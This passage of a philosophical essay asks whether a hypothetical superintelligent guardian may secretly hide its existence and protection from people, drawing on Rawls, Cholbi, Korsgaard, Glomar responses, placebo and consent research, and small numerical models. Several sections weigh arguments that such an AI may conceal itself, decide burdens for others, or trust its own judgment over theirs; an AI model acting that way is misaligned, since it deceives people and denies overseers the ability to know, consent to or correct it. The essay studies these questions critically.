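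The argument against the guardian would be that institutions which shape people's whole lives are just only if people can know about them and their justification, and that the guardian shapes people's lives in this way without their knowing anything about it. The reason for the secrecy again makes no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Rawls, principles of justice must not depend on some citizens' ignorance of them to succeed, which seems to rule out effect-dependent secrecy directly. The guardian can answer that people may know all its principles without knowing that it exists. But Rawls also wanted everyone to recognize that their basic institutions were just, and people can't recognize this about an institution they have never heard of.

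The encyclopedia gives three arguments for requiring public rules. The first is based on political autonomy, the ability to understand and freely accept the constraints we live under. This is a good objection to a guardian that secretly slows science, but a weak one to a guardian that only rescues people. The second is based on civic friendship. Rawls compares citizens to the members of an orchestra, who take pride in playing well together, and the encyclopedia adds that they couldn't do so if they couldn't hear one another. Townspeople might take similar pride in keeping the river out, without knowing how much of the work the guardian did. The third is that people are more likely to support institutions they can see are just. A hidden guardian doesn't need their support, and in the passivity case publicity would make its arrangements less stable.

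The philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected the demand for public rules. He observed that during the Second World War everyone in Britain had a duty to "do his bit", although nobody could say exactly how much that was or check whether others were doing it. He thought that justice may require a good-faith effort even where there is no precise standard. This helps the guardian less than it might seem to, because the British knew they were at war.

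Defenders of public rules reply to Cohen that clear public standards matter more as the burdens on citizens grow. Without them, a conscientious person may sacrifice much more than justice requires. A woman who spends forty years on a flood wall that her town doesn't need is in roughly that position. However, the guardian may not be an institution in Rawls's sense. If it prevents one nuclear war in a century and otherwise does nothing, it may be more like good luck than like a court or a tax system.

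### Cholbi on who can judge a burden

The philosopher Michael Cholbi has asked what exactly is wrong with esoteric morality. The usual complaints are that it is deceptive, paternalistic or elitist, and he thinks that these will not move a consequentialist, who can reply that deception and paternalism are sometimes right. Cholbi's own objection is about evidence:

1. A moral theory asks people to live with certain benefits and burdens.
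2. Whether it is right to ask this depends partly on how much those benefits and burdens matter to the people who have them.
3. Those people have evidence about this that nobody else can fully obtain.
4. So nobody can justify the theory without consulting them.
5. Since a theory stands or falls as a whole, there is no good reason to consult them about the burdens and keep the rest from them.

The third premise draws on work by the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that people can't know what being a parent is like until they become one, however many parents they talk to. Cholbi thinks the same is true of watching a companion die in combat or being the first in a family to go to university. In his view, what people say about their own burdens deserves to be believed at first, but others can challenge it because people are sometimes wrong. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, thinks that ordinary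 morality asks too much of him and fails to notice how much he asks of his clerk.

The guardian hides itself rather than a moral theory, so Cholbi's argument doesn't apply to it exactly. But the guardian's policy also imposes burdens. One family loses a daughter the guardian could have saved, and one woman spends her working life on an unnecessary wall. The guardian has decided that these losses are worth it for the sake of everyone else. By Cholbi's reasoning, it can't be justified in thinking so until it has heard from the people who bear the losses, and it can't ask them directly without telling them what it has done. This is true whether it hides because people would object or because knowing would change them, even if its motives are perfect.

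The guardian could try to collect the evidence in other ways. It could arrange for people to answer questions about an imaginary guardian, much as De Brigard asked students about the experience machine. Since it watches everything, it may know how tired and proud the woman at the flood wall is better than she could say herself. It would be harder to find out how much she would mind having spent her life there in ignorance, because she doesn't mind yet and her guess about how she would feel might be wrong. The guardian could learn something from people who have discovered similar secrets, such as adults who find out that their parents had been quietly paying their debts. If this evidence is good enough, Cholbi's argument gives the guardian no reason to reveal itself.

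The last step of the argument is also open to doubt. People may be able to report their burdens without knowing the moral theory, just as a patient can tell her doctor where it hurts without knowing the diagnosis. Cholbi admits that a few people could gather everyone's reports and then choose a theory among themselves. He thinks they would have no good reason to ignore what the others thought about the rest of the theory. But a guardian that understood moral philosophy far better than anyone else might think its understanding was a good reason.

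### Complaints that an open guardian would also face

If an argument counts equally against a hidden guardian and an open one, it is a reason not to have such a guardian, or to find some way of controlling it, but it doesn't show what is wrong with hiding. Pettit's argument is the clearest example. The argument from accountability is partly an example too, because people could report mistakes to an open guardian but could not make it listen.

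Korsgaard objects to actions that depend on people's powerlessness as well as to those that depend on their ignorance, so even an open guardian would fail her test of possible consent if it forced its help on people who could not refuse. It could pass by letting them opt out, though this might be difficult if it has to watch everyone to protect anyone. Kahn discusses an objection by Japa Pallikkathayil, who imagines you looking out of your window to see whether people are wearing coats when a passer-by signals you to stop. Pallikkathayil thinks Korsgaard's test would absurdly forbid you to go on looking outside. Kahn replies that at most you would have to stop looking at that person. People cannot ask this of a hidden guardian, but an open one could stop watching anyone who asked, though it might then fail to notice when they needed help.

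The other three arguments are mainly about what people know. An open guardian could satisfy most of them by explaining what it does and why, and by asking people how its decisions affect them.

| Ground for publicity | Does it reach effect-dependent secrecy? | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Possible consent | Yes, if the guardian's purpose depends on what people do in ignorance | Silence can deny people a choice they are entitled to, even if nobody lies to them |
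| Manipulation | Yes, and more directly than it reaches hiding from opponents | People are entitled to the facts that the guardian withholds |
| Accountability | Yes, though a few inspectors might be enough | The guardian may be wrong about people or about itself |
| Non-domination | Yes, but because of the guardian's power, whether or not it hides | Unchecked power makes people unfree even when its holder is reliably kind |
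| Rawls's publicity condition | Yes, if the guardian counts as a basic institution | Justice requires that people can know about such institutions and the case for them |
| Cholbi's account | Yes, if it extends from moral theories to policies | The guardian can't learn enough about people's burdens without telling them about itself |

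## Whether people would object to the concealment, and whether they could authorise it

In the passivity case, we assumed that people who found out about the guardian would be delighted, but many real people would also be angry. A woman who had maintained a flood wall for most of her life might be glad that her town was safe and still ask why nobody had told her.

Her anger suggests a general problem with the distinction between the two kinds of secrecy. Effect-dependent secrets are facts that would change what people do or feel if they knew them, and people mostly want to know such facts because they plan their lives around them. People who discover an effect-dependent secret will therefore usually object to its having been kept from them, so the guardian in the passivity case is also avoiding an objection.

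People don't always object to having something kept from them. Few people resent their friends for hiding a surprise party, and many who learned as children that their parents filled the Christmas stockings later tell their own children the same story. But a guardian keeps adults from knowing whether their life's work is needed, and most of them would probably object.

One reply is that the need for secrecy does not depend on this objection. In the publicity test, we imagine that everyone had always known about the guardian. Nobody could then resent being kept in the dark, but the flood walls would still crumble. People can resent the concealment only if the guardian has already hidden from them, so their resentment can't be why it had to hide.

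People's objection can become a reason for secrecy later. After two centuries of hiding, people might be angry enough about the concealment to switch the guardian off, even though they would have welcomed it at the start. Either reason would then be enough to keep the guardian hidden, and its own secrecy would have created one of them. There is some evidence for this kind of reaction. In *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) worry that deceived patients may stop trusting doctors, and they cite findings that some research participants are distressed to learn that researchers deceived them. A guardian that foresaw such anger would have a reason to reveal itself early.

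A critic can answer that a justified objection counts whether or not it could defeat the policy. If a trustee steals from a child who will never find out, the child's complaint is just as strong even though it poses no threat to him. This is surely right, but it makes the publicity test irrelevant, because the guardian then acts wrongly if the objection is justified, whether or not disclosure would defeat the policy. A guardian that hid out of modesty, though it would work equally well in the open, would pass the test. The people it hid from would still have at least as good a complaint as people whose guardian needed secrecy, since it had less reason to hide.

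The distinction between the two reasons still explains why a secret is needed. But showing that a policy's effect depends on secrecy does not answer the complaint of the people who were kept from knowing. Whether that complaint is justified depends on whether they were entitled to the truth.

It also depends on what they would have wanted instead. We could ask the woman at the flood wall whether the guardian should reveal itself to the next town, where nobody knows about it yet. If she says no, because people who knew about it would let their wall crumble, she accepts the policy and is upset about her own part in it. If she says yes, even though she knows the wall would crumble, she objects to the policy itself. The guardian can't answer her by pointing to the floods it prevented, because she has already taken them into account.

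### A public rule about secrets

Suppose a woman tells her friends that she would love a surprise party some year. She has agreed to the secrecy, and the party can still surprise her because she doesn't know which year they will choose. A society might try something similar by adopting the rule "A protector may hide when knowledge of it would undo the protection." This is a higher-order maxim, a general principle about when a particular policy may be kept secret.

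The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the Glomar response as a model. Under its principle, an authority may refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists if it may legitimately withhold the document and even confirming its existence would defeat the purpose of withholding it. The encyclopedia says there is no reason why publishing this principle should defeat it, provided that people openly debate the legitimate grounds for withholding documents and that there are procedural checks. The principle differs from Sidgwick's secrecy about secrecy because everyone knows that the state sometimes acts on secret grounds.

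Several writers defend government secrecy in this way. MacIntosh argues that voters can openly create institutions with the power to act in secret, and that elected representatives can oversee them without telling the public what those institutions are doing. Bruno (2017) argues in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* that the democratic ideals which require transparency, such as liberty and equality, also permit some concealment, for example in deliberation and dissent.

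However, almost any policy can pass the publicity test if we state its maxim generally enough. The encyclopedia gives the example of courts that aim at peace but let people think they aim at justice, because people accept decisions more readily if they seem just. Publishing that maxim could defeat it. But the courts could publish a more general one, that anyone may pretend to pursue one legitimate goal when this is the best way to pursue another. Even the embezzling minister could pass the test this way. She could announce that officials may keep private any payment whose disclosure would harm good government, and continue to embezzle under that rule.

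So if agents may choose how generally to describe what they are doing, almost everyone passes the test, but if they must mention every detail, the police fail it for not announcing the date of a raid. The Glomar principle depends mostly on the word "legitimately", which refers to a list of grounds, such as privacy, trade secrets and state security, that citizens can read and dispute. Without the list and the checks, an authority could use the principle to hide whatever it liked. It is therefore reasonable to require that outsiders be able to use any higher-order rule to condemn some secrets. The minister's rule fails this requirement because only she knows which payments it covers and why.

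The guardian's rule is flawed too. As worded, it also covers the shutdown case, because shutting the guardian down would undo its protection. People who adopted the rule out of worry about their own carelessness would also have allowed a guardian to hide from their objections. They could fix this by allowing a guardian to hide only when knowing about it would undo the protection even if nobody objected. But the guardian would still decide whether this condition was met, and nobody else would know there was a decision to review.

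Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, describes a related problem with emergency powers in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity*, an article on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Drawing on the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, she explains that even if we list every emergency that would justify suspending the law, a government facing an unlisted crisis can claim that the crisis justifies suspending the list. British ministers could veto the release of Cabinet minutes in "exceptional circumstances", and the Information Commissioner observed that the most important minutes would always count as exceptional. The Commissioner could see this happening, but if a guardian began by hiding to keep people careful and went on to hide for some weaker reason, nobody would notice that it had stretched the rule.

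Mokrosinska concludes that necessity cannot authorize secrecy through a rule laid down in advance. But she allows that secrecy may be vindicated, a term she takes from the philosopher David Owen. An act is vindicated if it was wrong but people, all things considered, have no reason to regret it. A guardian that saved the world might be vindicated. But if the secret never came out, the people it had wronged could never judge whether they regretted what it did.

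### One guardian or many secrets

Everyone knows that ballots are secret, but no one learns from this how a neighbour voted. An agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists (a Glomar response) even when there is none, so its refusal doesn't reveal whether there is one. In both cases the rule covers so many situations that people who know it learn almost nothing about any particular one.

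A rule about a single guardian is different, because people would wonder why anyone had proposed it. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that a guardian exists. They put the chance of someone proposing the rule at 90% if there is a guardian, since its makers would probably want the rule, and at 5% if there isn't. Hearing the proposal should then raise their estimate that a guardian exists from 1% to about 15%. If the legislature ordered engineers to build a hidden guardian, people would be almost certain that they had one.

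Legislators could avoid this by adopting the rule long before anyone could build a guardian. They could also hide the guardian by making the rule part of a broad law that covered undercover police and concealed safety devices as well. But the broader the law, the less people would understand that they were agreeing to a superintelligence that watched over their whole lives, which would make their agreement less meaningful.

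### Whether telling people spoils the effect

In *Placebos without Deception*, Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010) tested doctors' long-held belief that placebos work only if patients don't know what they are taking. Of 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, 37 received pills from a bottle labelled "placebo pills" and 43 received no pills but the same attention from staff. After three weeks, 59% of the placebo group reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the other group. On a scale where 4 meant no change and 5 meant slightly improved, the averages were 5.0 and 3.9.

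The patients had answered an advertisement for a "mind-body" study, and staff spent about fifteen minutes explaining to them why placebos might help. The trial suggests that an open placebo is better than no pill, but because no group received placebos deceptively, it doesn't show how much better a secret one would have been.

The evidence has grown since then, and the average effect looks modest. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 randomized trials with 4,648 participants. It reported effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate.

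| Trials or outcomes | Average effect of open placebos |
|---|---|
| All trials | 0.35 |
| What people reported about themselves | 0.39 |
| Objective measures | 0.09, not distinguishable from zero |
| With a persuasive explanation | 0.38 |
| Without a persuasive explanation | 0.11, not distinguishable from zero |

Only eight comparisons lacked a persuasive explanation, and the difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. A later migraine trial fits the general pattern. *Open-Label Placebos as Adjunct for the Preventive Treatment of Migraine* (Kleine-Borgmann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) found that three months of open placebos did not reduce the number of days patients had headaches, although the patients reported less disability and a better quality of life.

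Fendel and colleagues left out comparisons with deceptive placebos, so their figures don't show how much disclosure weakens a placebo's effect either. Lembo, Kelley and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring this in *Open-label placebo vs double-blind placebo for irritable bowel syndrome*, which randomly assigned patients to an open placebo, a double-blind placebo or no pill for six weeks. According to ACRP's *Open-Label (Honest) Placebos May Work as Well as Double-Blind Placebos* (2021), symptoms improved equally with both kinds of placebo. But as Miller and colleagues point out, patients in a double-blind trial know that they may be getting a placebo. So the trial compared patients who knew they were taking a placebo with patients who were unsure, and a patient whose doctor lied to her might respond differently.

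Researchers have also studied the effect of telling people about a default, an option that takes effect unless someone chooses another. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in hypothetical instructions for end-of-life medical care, on forms with some choices already made. The defaults still influenced people who were told about them. In 2018 Hendrik Bruns and colleagues suggested an amount for people to give to climate protection. Telling participants that the suggestion might influence them, or explaining its purpose, did not significantly weaken its effect. Yavor Paunov and colleagues reported in 2019 that explaining a default can even make it more effective.

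These results are less reassuring about a known guardian than they may seem, because the people studied did not learn that an effort they were making was unnecessary. A patient who learns that her pill is a placebo can keep taking it and hope, and someone who learns about a default may have no strong reason to choose anything else. But a man who learns that a reliable guardian will hold back the river has a good reason to stop repairing his wall. The studies of safer cars and roofs are a better guide to what he will do, because people in those studies also learned that they had less to fear.

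The placebo research shows that experts can be wrong about what disclosure would ruin. Kaptchuk and colleagues tested this by telling 37 patients that their pills were placebos. A guardian could run a similar test by revealing itself to one remote island and seeing whether people there neglected their sea walls, though it would have to rely on them not to tell anyone.

### Agreeing to be deceived

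Under a rule about hidden guardians, people would know that something might be hiding from them, but not whether anything was. That is less than these studies' participants were told. A closer parallel is what Miller and colleagues call authorized deception, in which researchers warn people before they volunteer that the study will mislead them in some way. Miller and colleagues recommend a consent form which states that "the investigators have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study." The form adds that an ethics committee has checked the description of the major risks, and that the researchers will explain the deception at the end.

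Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tried this with 40 young adults. They randomly assigned people to two groups and gave only one the warning. They told everyone that they were testing a painkilling cream, which was really a moisturizer. They applied heat to each person's arm and secretly turned it down wherever they had put the supposed painkiller, so that it seemed to work. Then they applied equal heat to skin with the supposed painkiller and skin with an ordinary cream, and asked people to rate the pain from 0 to 10.

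The supposed painkiller reduced pain by an average of 1.05 points among people who had been warned and 1.40 among people who had not. The difference could easily have arisen by chance, and the warning did not noticeably affect people's mood. Most of the people who had been warned preferred having been told.

With so few participants, though, the study could have missed a large effect of the warning. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 points less relief to 0.9 points more, so the warning could have eliminated the placebo effect or strengthened it. In an earlier experiment that Miller and colleagues describe, Holmes and Bennett gave a weaker warning. They told some students that a few psychology experiments involve deception, and then falsely told them to expect painful electric shocks. Those students became as anxious as students who had received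 no warning.

These findings are mildly encouraging for a public rule, since people who know in general that they may be deceived can still respond to a particular deception. But Martin and Katz's participants had little to gain by working out what the researchers were hiding, and they learned the truth the same day. People living under a rule about guardians would have their whole lives to think about it, and anyone who guessed correctly could avoid a lot of work.

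### Suspecting a little

In the worked example, a slight suspicion that the guardian exists has little effect. A woman who thinks it exists with probability *p* chooses a risk of 2 + 2*p*. If *p* is 0.1, she chooses 2.2 instead of 2. If the guardian is real, the harm she expects to suffer rises only from 4 to 4.4, compared with 8 if she were certain of it. If there is no guardian, her net benefit falls only from 4 to 3.96.

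Suppose again that each unit of risk does 3 units of harm to other people, and that the guardian is real.

| Probability she gives the guardian | Risk she chooses | Net benefit to her | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 12.76 | 6.6 | 6.16 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 13.75 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 4 |

Complete secrecy is better here than complete openness, but a little suspicion is better than either, because it leads her to take some worthwhile risks. So a guardian concerned about the total would have no reason to suppress a public rule that left people mildly suspicious.

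The example assumes that people respond in proportion to the probability. Real people might ignore a 10% chance of rescue, or rely on it completely. MacIntosh points out that a law can influence people who only suspect it exists, as when they avoid saying things the government might punish. People who suspected that a guardian existed might likewise relax more than the odds justified.

The table also assumes that the guardian certainly exists while people think it probably doesn't. A society that was honest about the odds could not arrange this. If it announced that it would secretly protect one town in ten, chosen at random, people would rightly put their chance of protection at 10% and choose a risk of 2.2. Because nine towns in ten would have no guardian, the average total would be −1.76, even if risk-taking did no more harm to others in those towns than in the protected one. Openly protecting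 everyone would produce 4. If the society protected more towns, people would have reason to be more confident of protection, so it could never protect most people while honestly leaving them to think they were probably unprotected.

A doctor treating one patient has an easier task. In Relias Media's *Placebo effect eases pain*, a researcher named Schafer suggests that a doctor managing pain after surgery could tell the patient that a placebo will replace her drug at some point, and conceal only when. Schafer thinks the placebo might keep working even after she is sure the switch has happened, because her body has learned to respond to the treatment. Flood walls need people to keep repairing them, so a guardian that concealed only the date of its arrival should expect people to relax once they were sure it had come.

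People can honestly doubt that a guardian exists even when it does. If their ancestors adopted the rule and nobody knows whether anyone ever built a guardian, 10% might be a reasonable estimate of the chance that one exists. But it would be reasonable only because they lacked evidence, and the guardian controls most of the evidence.

### Consent in advance

Martin and Katz's participants each consented for themselves and could leave at any time. A guardian that holds back a river protects the whole town, so it can't easily act only for those who agree. The town would have to vote, and the majority would decide for everyone. Majorities already authorize police raids on people who object to them. But if Korsgaard is right that nobody may treat people in a way they have no chance to refuse, a majority cannot consent on behalf of someone who voted no.

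A person could perhaps refuse some kinds of protection individually. A climber who wanted the danger to be real could sign a public register stating that if any guardian exists, it must let her fall. A guardian could respect her wishes without revealing itself, since her fall would look like any other. It would be much harder to satisfy someone who welcomed the protection but wanted to know about it, because she might tell everyone else.

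A rule allowing hidden guardians would bind later generations who never agreed to it. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that every constitution and law should therefore expire after nineteen years. If the rule about guardians expired in the same way, any hidden guardian would have to reveal itself unless people voted to renew the rule. This would be better than a permanent rule, but while people can see how a constitution they inherit has worked, they would have to vote on this rule without knowing whether anyone had ever used it, or whom a guardian had allowed to drown.

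People's silence about a hidden guardian can't be taken as consent to it. Some philosophers have argued that people who go on living in a country tacitly consent to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority just because he declines to jump into the sea. People under a hidden guardian don't even know that they are under its authority.

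People could withdraw their consent without knowing whether the rule was in use, by voting that any guardian that exists must show itself. If none appeared, they couldn't tell whether there was no guardian or whether one had ignored the vote. The right to withdraw would therefore work only if the guardian was willing to respect it.

A standing board of inspectors might help. It would have to exist whether or not there was a guardian, so that its existence wouldn't give the guardian away, just as an agency gives Glomar responses even when it has no document. If there was a guardian, the inspectors could make sure it learned of the vote and expose it if it stayed hidden despite the vote. But the public would have to trust the inspectors without being told whether there was a guardian.

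Tegmark's protector god suggests a way to make consent better informed. Suppose that everyone knows about a guardian and votes for it to go into hiding and erase their memories of it, including the vote. They know exactly what they are agreeing to, and afterwards the vote can't reveal the guardian's existence. This may be the best case for authorized secrecy, at least if the vote is unanimous. But once people have forgotten their decision, they can't reconsider it. By contrast, a man who gives a friend his car keys before a party can ask for them back in the morning because he remembers who has them. Children born after the vote will also be in the same position as people who were never asked.

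### What people would have agreed to

A guardian that never held a vote might claim that people would have agreed to let it hide if it had asked them. Surgeons rely on a similar claim when they operate on an unconscious patient, but they can't ask her, the operation can't wait, and they tell her what they did when she wakes up. The guardian hides for decades from people it could ask about the rule.

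Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday because I didn't know it was valuable. If I learn its value on Tuesday, you can't make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have accepted that price on Monday. Similarly, even if people would have agreed to a hidden guardian before they knew what they would lose by it, that doesn't bind them to it once they know.

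The claim might instead be that the policy is good enough for everyone that reasonable people would accept it. MacIntosh defends some secret laws in roughly this way. He thinks a secret arrangement can be right if it gives everyone better prospects than any alternative and people would otherwise ruin it through ignorance or weakness of will. But then the benefits justify the arrangement, and appealing to consent adds little to that justification.

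What people would accept also depends on the alternatives. In the worked example, suppose that everyone is alike and suffers an equal share of the harm that others cause. A hidden guardian gives each person a total of 6, and an open guardian that helps everyone unconditionally gives each person 4. People would choose the hidden guardian if these were the only options. But they would prefer an open guardian that kept its word to protect only people whose risk was 2.5 or less, because it would give each of them 6.25. So a guardian that claims people would have agreed to its secrecy has to say which other options they would have had.

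MacIntosh also argues that officials can sometimes discover what the public really wants without asking. By his account, the leaders of Canada's political parties have long had a little-known pact to keep proposals to restore capital punishment out of Parliament, because they think such proposals would not express the people's true will. Even people who like the result may think that Canadians who wanted a debate have a complaint. But those Canadians can at least find out about the pact and vote for somebody else.

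A guardian has less excuse for guessing whether people would agree to its concealment, because they can debate a rule about hidden protectors without learning whether they have one. If they rejected the rule, the guardian could no longer claim that they would have agreed. If it prevented the debate because it expected them to reject the rule, it would be staying hidden to avoid their objection, even if it had first hidden only to keep them careful.
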